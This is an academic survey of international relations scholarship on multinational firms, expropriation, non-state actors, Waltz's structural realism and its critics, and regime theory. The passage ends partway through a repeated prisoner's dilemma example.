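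Kobrin gave four explanations for the fall in seizures. By 1976 governments had already taken most of the mines and oil fields. Memories of colonial rule were fading. Officials had become better at taxing and regulating firms, so governments could get what they wanted without owning the firms. And after the oil shocks many countries had heavy debts and needed foreign capital. Kobrin gave most weight to the officials' growing abilities. If he was right, the fall in seizures does not show that firms had recovered their power, since a government that can collect $100 million a year from a mine has little reason to seize it. Counts of seizures cannot settle this, because they leave out higher taxes and forced renegotiation.

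Kennedy doubted that bargaining power was the main cause. He counted 598 acts between 1960 and 1985. More than 300 governments held power in the 79 countries he studied, and 28 of them carried out 374 of the acts. Most of the 28 had come to power through a coup, a revolution or an anticolonial war, in countries that depended heavily on foreigners. They seized banks, farms and factories as well as mines. The obsolescing bargain cannot easily explain why a government would seize investments of different ages and kinds all at once. Dependency theorists would find this less surprising, because many of these governments objected to foreign control itself. The two accounts are compatible, however, if radical governments wanted to seize foreign firms and could do so because the firms had already sunk their investments.

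The pattern across industries favors Vernon's view. *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) reports that farming, mining and oil typically account for about 40 percent of acts of expropriation but only about 22 percent of developing countries' output. Mining and oil make up most of that 40 percent, and their prices swing widely. When a government's share is a fixed percentage of sales, most of the gain from a sudden price rise goes to the firm, which makes seizure more tempting.

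Manufacturing fits this pattern less well. A government that takes over a car plant gets the building and the current model, but next year's model, the imported parts and the foreign dealers stay with the parent company. The firm renews its bargaining power each time it brings in something new. In a 1987 study of 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries, Kobrin found that bargaining power mattered for how much of a subsidiary the parent owned. He also found that the firms' power did not fall steadily over time the way it did in mining.

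Even in mining, governments and foreign firms can strike new bargains after an expropriation. Bolivia took over Standard Oil's business in 1937, invited foreign firms back in the 1960s, seized Gulf Oil's concessions in 1969, privatized once more, and moved against foreign oil companies again in 2006. Venezuela nationalized its oil in 1976, brought companies back in the 1990s with royalties as low as 1 percent, and later seized several of their projects. Hajzler argues that both sides made these deals with the past in mind, because a risky country can offer mineral rights so cheaply that a firm will accept the chance of losing them. He found that natural resources made up 35 percent of foreign direct investment in countries that had recently expropriated, compared with 16 percent in the others.

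### Vernon's second thoughts

In 1973 Arab oil producers imposed an embargo, and the members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) raised the price of oil steeply. Within a few years, as Gilpin recounts, governments that the oil companies had considered powerless nationalized many of the companies' subsidiaries. Few events did more to discredit the idea in Vernon's title that sovereignty was at bay. Yet the nationalizations were also a very large example of the obsolescing bargain, so they fitted his argument rather well.

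Vernon did not claim to have foreseen them. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) describes his evident frustration in 1981 at having missed the crisis. He concluded that scholars always risk overlooking the factor that turns out to control events. He also complained that nearly everyone remembered his book's title but hardly anyone remembered its contents. A textbook from Open Textbooks (2015) still misreads him as arguing that technology and interdependence were making the nation-state an anachronism.

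Vernon restated his case as three propositions: most governments would be reluctant to give up the benefits that multinational firms bring; a subsidiary can never serve one country's interests single-mindedly, because it belongs to a global network; and governments will use that network to influence one another. Such use had caused many of the disputes among rich countries. Kobrin cites a study of 16 conflicts among Atlantic countries over multinational firms. Twelve of them arose from American attempts to apply the Trading with the Enemy Act abroad.

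The home government did not always win such disputes. In 1964 the US Treasury learned that the French subsidiary of Fruehauf, an American company, had agreed to supply trailers to a French truck maker, which planned to export them to China. Washington told the parent company to cancel the contract. A French court then put an administrator in charge of the subsidiary, and the sale went ahead. Washington had only needed to block a sale when it stopped IBM-France from selling computers, but in this case a French court could take over the subsidiary and complete the sale.

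Kobrin thinks much of the debate confused legal sovereignty with a government's freedom to choose its policies and its ability to make them work. In his view, traditional multinational firms reduced that freedom and ability but not legal sovereignty, since every subsidiary still operated under the law of some territory. He thinks this became less true as firms turned into looser networks of alliances and electronic links.

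### The United Nations code of conduct

Vernon believed that no single government could supervise a firm operating in dozens of countries, and he wanted firms to answer to an international organization. Governments tried something similar at the United Nations. In 1972 a journalist published documents showing that ITT, an American telephone company with property in Chile, had tried to get the US government to keep Allende from power. Chile took the matter to the UN. By 1975 governments had set up a commission and a research center on "transnational corporations", the UN's name for multinational firms, and in 1977 they began negotiating a code of conduct.

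Developing countries wanted a code under which firms would obey local law, stay out of politics and disclose information. Rich countries wanted the code to be voluntary and insisted that it also set rules for how host governments treated firms, including what compensation they owed after a seizure. The two sides could not agree whether international law or only the host's own law governed that treatment. Soviet-bloc governments argued that the code should not cover their state-owned enterprises.

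Most of the code's text was ready by the early 1980s, but by then the debt crisis had left many developing countries competing for the investment they had hoped to regulate. Daugirdas (2026) writes in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that developing countries' efforts to regulate firms through the UN and similar bodies had largely fizzled by the mid-1980s. In 1992, governments formally gave up on the code and stopped running the research center as an independent body. They instead signed large numbers of bilateral treaties, many of which protected investors. Reviewing this record in 1998, Vernon concluded that the world was not ready, "if it ever will be", for strong global principles on the treatment of multinational firms.

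This failure is partly consistent with all three of Gilpin's models. Liberals can argue that poor countries came to value investment more than control. Dependency theorists can answer that debt left those countries little choice, and that rich governments had protected their own firms throughout. Mercantilists can argue that the code failed because governments disagreed, and that the firms benefited without having to defeat any government.

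Dependency theorists also had to concede that foreign investment did not always prevent industrial growth. In *Dependent Development* (1979), the sociologist Peter Evans showed that Brazil had industrialized through an alliance of foreign firms, local business and the state, although he thought that most Brazilians gained little from it. By the 1980s, as Gilpin notes, firms from Brazil, India and South Korea were investing abroad. The more defensible form of the theory concerned who controlled industrial growth and who benefited from it.

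### Triangular diplomacy

By 1991 relations between firms and governments had become friendlier. Eden (1991), in *Sovereignty at Bay*, introduced a set of journal articles on these relations by Vernon, Strange and others, including one by the economist John Dunning on the shift from confrontation to cooperation. The business scholar John Stopford and Susan Strange offered an explanation that year in *Rival States, Rival Firms*. They argued that governments were now competing less for territory and more for world market share, because a government that fell behind in wealth would eventually lose its security and its popularity.

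New products had become expensive to develop and quickly went out of date, so firms had to sell in many countries at once to recover their costs. They needed governments to let them in, and governments needed them for technology and access to buyers abroad. Stopford and Strange concluded that diplomacy had become triangular. Governments still bargained with one another, but they also bargained with firms, and firms bargained among themselves over alliances, licenses and joint ventures. The outcome of one negotiation could change the terms of another. If two governments cut tariffs between them, for example, a firm no longer needs a factory in each country, and both governments have less to offer it.

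Stopford and Strange drew on more than fifty firms and about a hundred investment projects in Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya. Relations between firms and governments varied widely from one project to another, which is hard to reconcile with any general claim that power was shifting towards either side. A government with a large home market, such as Brazil's, can bargain with access to that market, while a smaller country has to offer something else, such as a reliable place to export from.

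The triangle describes such bargaining better than the state-centric diagram that Nye and Keohane had criticized, and it adds the dealings among firms that their 1971 framework had treated only briefly. It identifies the bargainers but does not predict which of them will gain more. To predict that, a scholar still needs something like Vernon's questions about what each side has and what it would lose by walking away. Realists could accept much of this. Gilpin had already written in 1987 that strategic bargaining between companies and governments was increasingly deciding patterns of trade, though he still explained the wider order by the power of states.

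### The retreat of the state

Strange went further in her own work. In *Wake Up, Krasner! The World has Changed* (1994), a reply to a leading realist, she argued that scholars must analyze all the groups with interests in the international system, not just states. In *The Retreat of the State* (1996), she claimed that world markets had become more powerful than the governments that supposedly had final authority over them. She attributed this to faster technical change and the rising cost of capital, which had moved power from governments to markets since 1945. She thought that some of that power had passed to firms and that some of it was not being exercised by anyone.

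Unlike Nye and Keohane, Strange did not require an actor to intend its influence. For her, a firm has power if its presence shapes the choices open to other people, so bankers whose currency sales force a devaluation have power even if they did not intend that result. This definition is so wide that almost any large organization counts as powerful, and it is harder to say what would count as evidence against the claim that one is.

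Her evidence came from telecommunications, insurance, the large accounting firms, cartels and organized crime. One would expect private power to be strong in these fields, and she did not compare them systematically with fields where governments had kept control. She conceded that the retreat was uneven. The United States had lost much less authority than other states and had itself promoted many of the changes, which is close to what Gilpin had argued. She also acknowledged that governments were interfering more than ever in their citizens' daily lives, even as they lost control over growth, employment and the value of money.

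### Firms as rule-makers

If firms had taken over work that governments used to do, they might also be making rules. Claire Cutler, Virginia Haufler and Tony Porter considered this possibility in *Private Authority and International Affairs* (1999). They distinguished authority from influence. A firm or group of firms has authority when others accept its decisions as legitimate and follow them as they would a rule. Credit-rating agencies are a common example. A lower rating makes borrowing more expensive, so finance ministers often act to avoid one, even though the agencies cannot order a government to cut its budget.

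In such a case it is hard to tell whether the minister accepts the agency's right to judge or simply fears the higher interest rate. Governments have also made the agencies more important. Since 1975 American regulators have written the ratings of approved agencies into their own rules, so some financial institutions have had to pay attention to the ratings whatever they thought of their quality.

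Accounting standards are a clearer case of private rule-making. As Daugirdas recounts, professional accounting associations in ten countries set up the body that became the International Accounting Standards Board. No government had to adopt its financial reporting standards, but by 2010 more than a hundred countries had. As the standards acquired legal force, critics objected that the board was not accountable and had no members from outside business. Governments then created a government-controlled monitoring board to oversee the standards board.

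Daugirdas concludes from cases like this that states act as gatekeepers, who let private bodies into rule-making and can later restrict or exclude them. That is a fair reading of the accounting case, where national law gave the standards their force. It is less certain that a government could easily reverse its decision. If a country dropped the shared standards, foreign investors would find its companies' accounts harder to read, and this disadvantage grows with the number of other countries that keep the standards.

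## The realist case for leaving non-state actors out, and its critics, 1979 to 1998

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states decide how freely other actors can operate, which gave realists a reason to leave firms, churches and terrorist groups out of their theory. He acknowledged that states "are not and never have been the only international actors", so critics could not refute him by pointing to others. They had to show that his theory failed at its own task, or that the task was too narrow.

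### Structure and process

Waltz wanted to explain why international politics looks so similar from one century to the next, even though governments, weapons and alliances keep changing. He looked for the reason in how states are positioned relative to one another, which he called structure. Process is what happens within that structure, such as trade, investment, bargaining and forming alliances.

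*Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (Ruggie 1983), a long review of the book, identifies three parts in Waltz's concept of structure. The first is the ordering principle, which is hierarchy inside a country and anarchy between countries. The second is the division of tasks among the units, which Waltz dropped for international politics because states that cannot rely on anyone else all try to do the same jobs for themselves. The third is the distribution of capabilities, which he measured by counting the great powers.

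He reasoned from these few parts that states will look after themselves if they want to survive and nobody protects them. Some will arm or find allies, and the others must copy them or fall behind, so states tend to balance against the strongest state. When there are two great powers, each balances mainly through its own efforts, while three or more also rely on alliances.

In this theory, multinational firms are part of process. Waltz concluded that the great powers depended on one another less in the 1970s than before 1914, because the United States and the Soviet Union were so large that they did most of their business at home. He thought writers on interdependence had discovered how complicated processes were but lost sight of how structure affects them.

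### The market analogy

Waltz defined the international system by its major states, following a rule he took from economics. If three companies sell 90 percent of a country's cement and two hundred small ones sell the rest, economists call the market an oligopoly, meaning that a few sellers dominate it. They know about the small companies, but they define the market by the big ones because those largely determine how everyone else must compete.

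Transnationalists had objected that states could no longer control their surroundings, that their societies were entangled, and that outsiders constrained them. Waltz replied that this is even truer of firms, yet economists still define markets in terms of firms. Firms rarely control their markets, constantly merge and buy one another, and face government regulation.

The reply is good, but it shows how limited the claim is. Economists count firms because they want to explain prices and output, and someone with a different question about the same industry might start with trade unions or regulators. The analogy therefore justifies using a theory of states to explain war and alliances, but gives less support for using one to explain who writes accounting standards. Waltz accepted a limit of this kind in 1986, when he wrote that his theory explained "a small number of big and important things".

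### Weak states, strong companies and the threshold

Waltz also had a substantive reason for putting states first. He thought that states set the terms for other actors, even if they leave them alone for long periods, by letting informal rules develop or by changing rules that no longer suit them. He was struck by how well weak states could obstruct strong international companies, and by how much attention the companies paid to those states. A company needs permits, courts, ports and safe premises, and even a poor government can usually withhold these on its own territory.

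A state that can only obstruct a company has much less power over it than one that can direct it, as IBM's experience in India illustrates. In the 1970s India required most foreign companies to reduce their holdings in Indian subsidiaries to 40 percent. IBM, then the world's dominant computer maker, refused to share ownership and left in 1978. India could keep IBM out but could not make it stay on Indian terms, and Indian customers had to do without its newer machines. IBM came back in 1992 in a joint venture with an Indian company, Tata.

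The claim that states set the terms even when they do nothing is hard to test. If a firm gets its way, Waltz can reply that governments allowed it, and if a government stops the firm, that also supports his claim. Evidence against it would have to come from a government that tried hard to impose its terms and failed. Britain came close to providing such evidence on 16 September 1992. The Bank of England spent billions of pounds of reserves and raised interest rates to defend the pound's fixed value against currency traders, but by the evening the government had given up. However, ministers had chosen to let capital move freely, and they could have restricted it again, though the consequences would have been serious.

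Waltz could also have answered that Britain was no longer a great power. He held that a theory that denies states the central role would be needed only if non-state actors came to rival or surpass the great powers, "not just a few of the minor ones", and he saw no sign of this. By that standard, comparisons between corporate sales and the national product of small countries, like the one Nye and Keohane had cited, are irrelevant even when they use the right figures.

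The threshold is very high. Waltz ranked states by population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. A modern company has no population or territory and hardly any armed force, so it could be richer than most governments and still not come close. The nearest historical case is probably the English East India Company, which acquired most of what Waltz counted. At the beginning of the nineteenth century it had an army of roughly 200,000 and ruled much of India. In 1858, after a large part of its army had mutinied, the British Parliament passed a law that ended the company's rule and took over its territories.

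But Waltz's threshold is a test for when theorists should stop treating states as central. Keohane and Nye said they had wanted only to add other actors beside states, and the threshold doesn't cover that. A theorist can accept everything Waltz wrote about the great powers and still think that a theory that included firms would explain more.

### The bet on states

Waltz supported his choice of units with a bet. He named six states (the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda) and five firms (Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and Massey-Ferguson) and asked which were likely to be around in a hundred years. He bet on the states, "perhaps even on Uganda".

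By 2026, 47 years later, five of the six states and four of the five firms had survived. The only state to disappear was the Soviet Union, which broke up into fifteen countries in December 1991. Uganda survived an invasion in the year the book appeared and a later civil war. Ford, IBM, Shell and Unilever are still in business, though Shell and Unilever have each merged their British and Dutch parent companies into one British company. Massey-Ferguson, a Canadian maker of farm machinery, needed a government-backed rescue in 1981 and renamed itself Varity in 1986. In 1994 it sold the tractor business to AGCO, an American company that still uses the Massey Ferguson name, and Varity itself disappeared in later mergers.

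The states and firms on Waltz's own list have survived nearly equally well, but he picked some of the largest and most durable firms in the world. Broader counts support his claim that firms die more often than states. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues found in 2015 that about half of publicly traded North American companies disappear within roughly ten years, many of them through mergers. Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), counted 66 deaths among the 207 states that had existed since 1816. That rate is far lower but not negligible, and most of those states died by force.

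Even if states outlast firms, as the bet predicts, a high death rate cannot be a reason to leave a kind of actor out of a theory. Economists still define markets by firms, although firms fail all the time. The test should be whether firms as a class keep their position when individual firms fail, as the great powers did for three centuries while particular countries rose and fell.

The Soviet Union, the one state Waltz got wrong, was one of the two great powers in the system he was describing. Ruggie recounts that Waltz had called this system robust and thought that only a politically united Europe might change the number of great powers in the foreseeable future. Waltz was not persuaded that the Soviet collapse had damaged his theory. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he maintained that only a change of the system itself would require new thinking about how states behave,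 and that a fall in the number of great powers was a change within the system. He pointed out that even nuclear weapons, perhaps the greatest such change in history, had left states to provide for their own security.

### Ruggie's missing dimension

Ruggie judged Waltz's theory on its own terms and found that it could not describe the most important change in international politics of the last thousand years, the shift from the medieval system to the modern one. Medieval Europe had no central ruler, so by Waltz's definition it was an anarchy, as modern Europe is. The theory could then distinguish the two only by how capabilities were distributed among their members, though they clearly differed in other ways.

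Ruggie traced the problem to the part of structure that Waltz had dropped. Waltz took "differentiation" to mean that units do different things, and he saw no use for the term because states all do much the same things. Ruggie replied that in sociology it refers to the principle that separates the units. Modern states are separate in the way private estates are, because each excludes the others from its land. A medieval lord's land was often subject to several titles, and his authority was a personal right that came with obligations to other lords.

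He borrowed an example from the historian Joseph Strayer. A king of France might write to three rulers on the same day. The count of Flanders was his unruly vassal. The count of Luxembourg was a prince of the Holy Roman Empire who drew a regular pension from the French king. The king of Sicily ruled his own state and belonged to the French royal house. It would be hard to say which of these letters were foreign policy. Cities, trade associations, commercial leagues and even universities could also count as legitimate political actors for some purposes and might have the right to send embassies.

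If Ruggie is right, an organization is a "non-state actor" because of a modern principle for separating political units, and that principle can change while anarchy stays the same. The end of the Middle Ages was neither a new distribution of capabilities nor the replacement of anarchy by hierarchy, the only two kinds of change Waltz allowed for.

Ruggie also thought Waltz had left out a cause of change. He borrowed the idea of dynamic density from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, meaning the quantity, speed and variety of dealings within a society. When dealings multiply, old property rights may stop working. Ruggie cited the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas, who explained the end of the medieval order partly by population pressure, wider markets and rulers' search for revenue. Waltz treated such things as process, which is shaped by structure but never changes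 it. Ruggie's argument is a better objection to Waltz's threshold than any list of large companies, because on his account banks and firms could help to transform the system through the volume of their business, even if none of them ever matched a great power.

Ruggie argued only that continuity in Waltz's theory was "a product of premise even before it is hypothesized as an outcome". He did not try to show that Waltz was wrong to expect continuity. In earlier work he had tentatively concluded that denser global dealings had so far led states to adapt their exclusive rights without giving them up. He also rejected the view that interdependence made sovereignty irrelevant, noting that governments constantly interfere with private property and nobody concludes that private property has stopped mattering.

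Markus Fischer defended the realist position in 1992, arguing that feudal lords talked about Christian unity but fought, formed alliances and balanced against one another much as modern states do. Rodney Hall and Friedrich Kratochwil disputed his reading of the history the following year. If Fischer was right, the medieval system differed from the modern one in its principles but not much in the conflicts Waltz most wanted to explain. Ruggie's main point still stands even then, because a theory that does not distinguish the two systems could not capture a similar change in the future.

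### Bull's new medievalism

Hedley Bull had already considered such a change in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He called it a new medievalism, a secular version of the medieval order in which authorities overlap and people have several loyalties. He imagined a British government that shared its authority with bodies in Scotland, Wales and Wessex, a European authority in Brussels, and world authorities in New York and Geneva, so extensively that nobody could meaningfully call it supreme in its own territory.

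Bull examined five trends that might point to a new international system: states joining in regional groups, states breaking up, private groups using international violence, the growth of transnational organizations, and the technological unification of the world. He did not find that they added up to one. States had always existed alongside other actors, he argued, so the presence of those actors did not show that the system had changed. For a new system to emerge, they would have to reduce the state's supremacy over its territory and citizens so far that the concept of sovereignty was no longer useful.

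That conclusion agrees with Waltz's, but Bull's test is more useful because he asked how much authority states had lost to all their rivals combined. That loss could in principle be large even if no single rival could match a great power, which was Waltz's test. Bull did not think such a change would necessarily be an improvement, since medieval Europe had been at least as violent as the state system that replaced it.

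### When non-state actors change state policy

By the 1990s most scholars had tired of asking whether states or other actors were winning. Risse (1999), in *Avances en el estudio de las relaciones transnacionales y la política mundial*, thought the debate of the 1970s had defined its subject too loosely, produced little research except on multinational firms, and in effect confirmed the state-centric view. Risse, who had earlier published as Thomas Risse-Kappen, proposed to ask when transnational actors succeed in changing a state's policy and when they fail.

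Risse-Kappen (1995), in *Bringing transnational relations back in*, defined transnational relations much as Nye and Keohane had, but required the interactions to be regular. He limited the research to organized actors and coalitions with political goals, leaving out flows of money or television programs. To change a country's policy, a transnational actor has to gain access to that country's political system and then help form a coalition strong enough to make the change.

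He argued that both steps depend on a country's domestic structure, meaning how centralized its government is, how well organized its society is, and whether the ties between them favor consensus or conflict. A centralized government can keep foreigners out by refusing visas, licenses or meetings, but if its leaders do listen, few others can block the result. A fragmented government gives outsiders many ways in, but it also gives their opponents many places to organize. In countries where parties, unions and employers govern by consensus, outsiders who win over those organizations may get results slowly, but they tend to last.

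His best case is the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s an international commission on disarmament, chaired by the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme, brought Western politicians together with Georgii Arbatov, who headed the Moscow institute for the study of the United States and Canada. The German Social Democrat Egon Bahr introduced the commission to the idea of common security, which holds that neither side can be safe while the other feels threatened. Western peace researchers and arms control experts had similar contacts with other Soviet institutes. These contacts had very little effect on Soviet policy while the old leadership was in power.

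Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985 and was willing to listen to Western experts. In February 1986 he told the Communist Party congress that security between the two superpowers could only be mutual, and in December 1988 he announced large unilateral troop cuts. Many of the same experts had easy access in Washington but achieved less there, because they could not win majority support in Congress and among the public. Risse also reports Matthew Evangelista's finding that the experts' influence in Moscow declined after 1991, when a more open political system also gave their opponents a voice.

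A realist would explain the Soviet retreat by economic decline. Risse-Kappen, in *Ideas do not float freely* (1994), replied that decline cannot explain the specific content of the new policy, since a declining power can respond in several ways. That seems right, and Gorbachev's speeches closely resemble the Palme commission's report. It is harder to show that the ideas changed his mind. He publicly acknowledged the resemblance, but he also had a political reason to please European Social Democrats, and Risse-Kappen conceded that the ideas both persuaded Soviet leaders and helped them justify what they wanted to do. The theory also depends heavily on the leader's willingness to listen, which domestic structure does not explain.

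International institutions also affect both steps. Where governments cooperate closely under agreed rules, officials and private groups meet more often and look less like foreigners. The rules also give some of them better arguments. Once most governments had accepted that nuclear weapons should not spread, a company that wanted to export nuclear technology had to argue that the sale complied with the rules. Risse describes how experts and foreign ministry officials in Western Europe prevailed over the nuclear industry and several economic ministries, so that France joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany tightened its export controls.

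The conclusion of *Bringing Transnational Relations Back In* rejects the earlier argument that growing interdependence reduces the role of the state. American companies, for example, needed their own government's help to enter the Japanese market. Risse adds that human rights campaigners need a state that can enforce the rights they win.

Most of this research addresses a different question from Waltz's. He wanted to explain patterns that recur whatever particular governments decide, while Risse-Kappen wanted to explain the decisions. The Soviet case bears on both questions, because Gorbachev's choices helped end the two-power system. If foreign experts influenced those choices even modestly, contacts that Waltz classed as process contributed to a change in structure, as Ruggie had said they could.

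### Krasner's dissent

In *Power Politics, Institutions, and Transnational Relations*, a chapter in the same 1995 volume, the realist Stephen Krasner conceded that Waltz's kind of realism explains little about transnational relations or domestic politics. But he denied that the existence of transnational actors counts against realism. He argued that in a world empire all dealings would be domestic, so transnational actors can exist only where there are several separate centers of authority. Under such anarchy, they will almost certainly appear unless states cut themselves off completely or leave all cross-border contact to officials.

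This argument rebuts the claim that the number of non-state actors alone refutes realism, but it does not help explain what those actors achieve. Krasner proposed, as Risse reports, that the more a transnational actor needs to operate legally inside a country, the stronger that government's bargaining position. Krasner also pointed out that the rich oil states of the Middle East owe much of their power to the multinational companies that developed their oil.

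The rule works well for mines, factories and airlines, but less well for people who spread information or make moral arguments, since a human rights group can publish a report on a country that has refused it entry. Risse concluded that control of territory matters less when influence depends on persuasion. But a government can still imprison the local people who supply the information.

### The boomerang

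The American political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied what happens when a government blocks local activists in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarizes their "boomerang" theory, in which the activists turn to international non-governmental organizations, which persuade foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on the government at home.

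Argentina is one of their main cases. After the military coup of March 1976, the security forces abducted and secretly killed thousands of people. Relatives and local human rights groups got no help from the courts, so they passed evidence abroad. Amnesty International sent a mission in November 1976 and published its findings the next year. The United States cut military aid and later held up export financing for hydroelectric equipment that Argentina wanted. In September 1978 Vice President Walter Mondale told the junta's leader, Jorge Videla, that the financing could go ahead if Argentina invited the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to investigate. The commission came a year later, and by then disappearances had fallen steeply.

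The sequence fits the theory, but by then the junta had also crushed the armed opposition and may have had fewer people it wanted to kill. The invitation to the commission is therefore better evidence of outside pressure than the fall in killings is. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) accepts that the local-international-local pattern is often accurate, but describes campaigns the model leaves out, which international organizations begin themselves before recruiting local partners. It is less clear whom those campaigns represent.

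A realist can point out that the boomerang worked in Argentina because the state applying the pressure was a superpower. But the distribution of capabilities cannot explain why American policy changed twice between 1976 and 1981, when American power over Argentina hardly changed. In June 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger privately told the junta's foreign minister that if there were things to be done, he should do them quickly. President Jimmy Carter's administration then applied pressure, and President Ronald Reagan's relaxed it. Waltz never claimed that his theory could explain such shifts, because he left the choices of particular governments to theories of foreign policy.

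## Regime theory and its critics, 1982 to 1996

While Waltz's critics argued about which actors mattered, other American scholars studied the rules that governments make with one another, which Waltz considered secondary. They wanted to explain why governments kept cooperating on trade in the 1970s even as the United States seemed to be losing its economic dominance. Many of them took the dollar's break with gold and the oil shock as signs of that decline. A leading theory, hegemonic stability theory, held that strong international rules need one dominant state to support them. Kindleberger had blamed the depression of the 1930s on the lack of such a state, because Britain could no longer lead and the United States would not. The theory implied that the trade and monetary rules Washington had sponsored in the 1940s should have been collapsing, yet in 1979 about a hundred governments completed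 a major round of trade negotiations.

Rules were also easier to argue about with realists than firms or churches were. A scholar could accept Waltz's picture of self-interested states with no world government and still ask why states so often agree to limit what they do. Anyone who studied firms or churches first had to persuade realists that these actors mattered.

### The four parts of a regime

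The journal *International Organization* devoted its spring 1982 issue to the new subject. Its editor, Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed most trade among market economies from 1948, illustrates all four parts:

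- Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. GATT's members believed that trade makes countries richer and that the tariff wars of the 1930s had made nearly everyone poorer.
- Norms are standards of behavior that set out rights and obligations. GATT's central norm was nondiscrimination, so a member that lowered a tariff for one country had to lower it for all the other members.
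- Rules tell members specifically what they must or must not do. A country that had promised to charge no more than 10 percent on imported shoes could not charge 12 percent.
- Decision-making procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out collective choices. GATT's members bargained over tariffs in long rounds, usually decided by consensus, and sent disputes to panels whose reports the losing side could block.

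Krasner treated principles and norms as the parts that define a regime. Governments can change the rules or procedures and keep the same regime, but changing the principles or norms replaces the regime or ends it. A regime weakens when its principles, norms, rules and procedures are no longer consistent with each other, or when members' conduct departs from them.

These categories are hard to apply. In the 1970s rich countries began charging lower tariffs on some goods from developing countries, which broke the norm of nondiscrimination. Representatives of the rich countries saw this as a change within the regime, because they considered it a temporary exception and insisted that developing countries would accept the ordinary rules as they grew richer. Representatives of developing countries saw it as a change of regime, because they wanted redistribution to replace nondiscrimination as the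 basic norm. Krasner took it as a sign that the regime had weakened.

He acknowledged that observed behavior alone cannot settle such disagreements. This makes it hard to show that regimes affect behavior, because a researcher who infers a norm from the fact that governments follow it cannot then use the norm to explain why they do.

Countries that bug embassies or give their spies diplomatic posts do so secretly, which suggests that they do not reject the norm protecting diplomats. In 1979, by contrast, Iran's government openly endorsed the seizure of American diplomats in Tehran, and Krasner counted this as a challenge to the diplomatic regime itself.

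### Three positions on whether regimes matter

The contributors to the special issue disagreed about whether regimes have any effect of their own. Strange thought they had little or none. In her view, power and interests explain what governments do, and arrangements between governments change as soon as either one does. Krasner called this the conventional structural position and thought most scholars of international relations held it. Waltz's theory implies something similar.

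Keohane, Arthur Stein and Robert Jervis took what Krasner called a modified structural position. They assumed self-interested states under anarchy but argued that regimes can matter when governments would all do worse acting separately than they could together. Stein distinguished two such situations. In the first, each government is tempted to break an agreement that benefits everyone, so they need rules about what counts as cheating. In the second, they mainly need to avoid an outcome none of them wants, as drivers avoid collisions by keeping to the same side of the road, and a simple convention may be enough. This argument doesn't apply where one side can gain only what the other loses, which is why Jervis found few regimes in military affairs.

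Oran Young, Raymond Hopkins and Donald Puchala thought regimes exist wherever people deal with one another regularly, because repeated behavior creates expectations and then obligations. Krasner named this position after Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist. Hopkins and Puchala kept more of the transnationalist approach than the other contributors. They treated states as abstractions and said the real actors were elites, who have ties abroad as well as at home. If every lasting pattern of behavior counts as a regime, it is hard to say what the world would look like without regimes, and so hard to test whether they make a difference. The modified structural position was easier to test, and it dominated the following decade.

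### Why governments want regimes

Keohane helped bring firms and banks into the field in 1971, but in *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane 1982) he tried to explain cooperation using states as the actors. He thought hegemonic stability theory covered only the supply of regimes. It might explain why a dominant state would supply common rules, but not why governments wanted them. It also could not explain why regimes change later than the distribution of power does, or why they were much more extensive in his own day than in the late nineteenth century, when Britain was supposedly dominant.

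He found his answer in the work of the economist Ronald Coase. In 1960 Coase had shown that people whose activities harm one another can bargain their way to an efficient result if the law makes clear who is liable, everyone is fully informed, and bargaining costs nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions, so governments miss agreements that would benefit all of them. Regimes can do only a little to establish legal liability, because no authority above states can enforce it, but they can do more to lower bargaining costs and provide information.

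A regime can save governments effort when they negotiate many agreements. Suppose an agreement takes 10 units of effort to negotiate from scratch and 4 under a regime that has procedures and basic norms, but setting up the regime takes 60. Five agreements take less effort to negotiate separately (50 units against 80), while twenty take less under the regime (140 against 200). Keohane therefore expected more demand for regimes in areas with many connected issues. He added that the connections can also make a regime harder to create, as governments discovered when they negotiated over the law of the sea in the 1970s.

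Bringing issues together also helps governments trade concessions. A country that loses from a cut in farm tariffs may accept it in return for a cut in industrial tariffs. Such trades are harder when the two issues belong to different regimes, because different ministries usually handle them and neither wants to make concessions for the other's benefit.

Information matters because a government may not know whether to trust its partners. They may sign an agreement without intending to comply, or make promises they cannot keep in bad times. A government that suspects this may refuse even a fair deal, like a buyer who suspects a used-car dealer of hiding defects. Regimes reduce this problem by setting standards and bringing officials into regular contact. Keohane thought governments whose officials talk freely with foreign colleagues would make better partners than secretive ones, because others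 can learn what they intend. He and Nye had once used such contacts as evidence against treating states as units, but he now valued them mainly because they helped states cooperate.

Keohane's argument explains how regimes could outlast American dominance. Once officials have built channels of communication, governments have a reason to keep them even if no single state would be willing to create them again. The argument fits the 1970s, but Keohane did not say how long regimes should survive after dominance declines, so it is consistent with both five years and fifty.

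He also did not claim that regimes are always good or fair. Powerful states can restrict the choices of weaker ones before negotiations begin, and a weak state may join a regime only because staying out would be worse. Some regimes, such as cartels, may harm outsiders more than they help members.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Keohane observed that deception brings less benefit in a continuing relationship than in a single encounter. A simple game quantifies this for two governments that have agreed not to subsidize their exporters. If both comply, each receives a reward of R = 3. If both cheat, each receives P = 1. If only one cheats, it receives T = 5 and the other receives S = 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made these payoffs familiar in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

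If the governments play once, each does better by cheating. It receives 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and receive 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

Now suppose the two governments play indefinitely. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one point received in the next round. It is close to 1 for a patient government that expects the relationship to last, and lower if the government is impatient or the relationship may end. Each time a government cheats, the other detects it with probability q. Once cheating is detected, both governments cheat forever.

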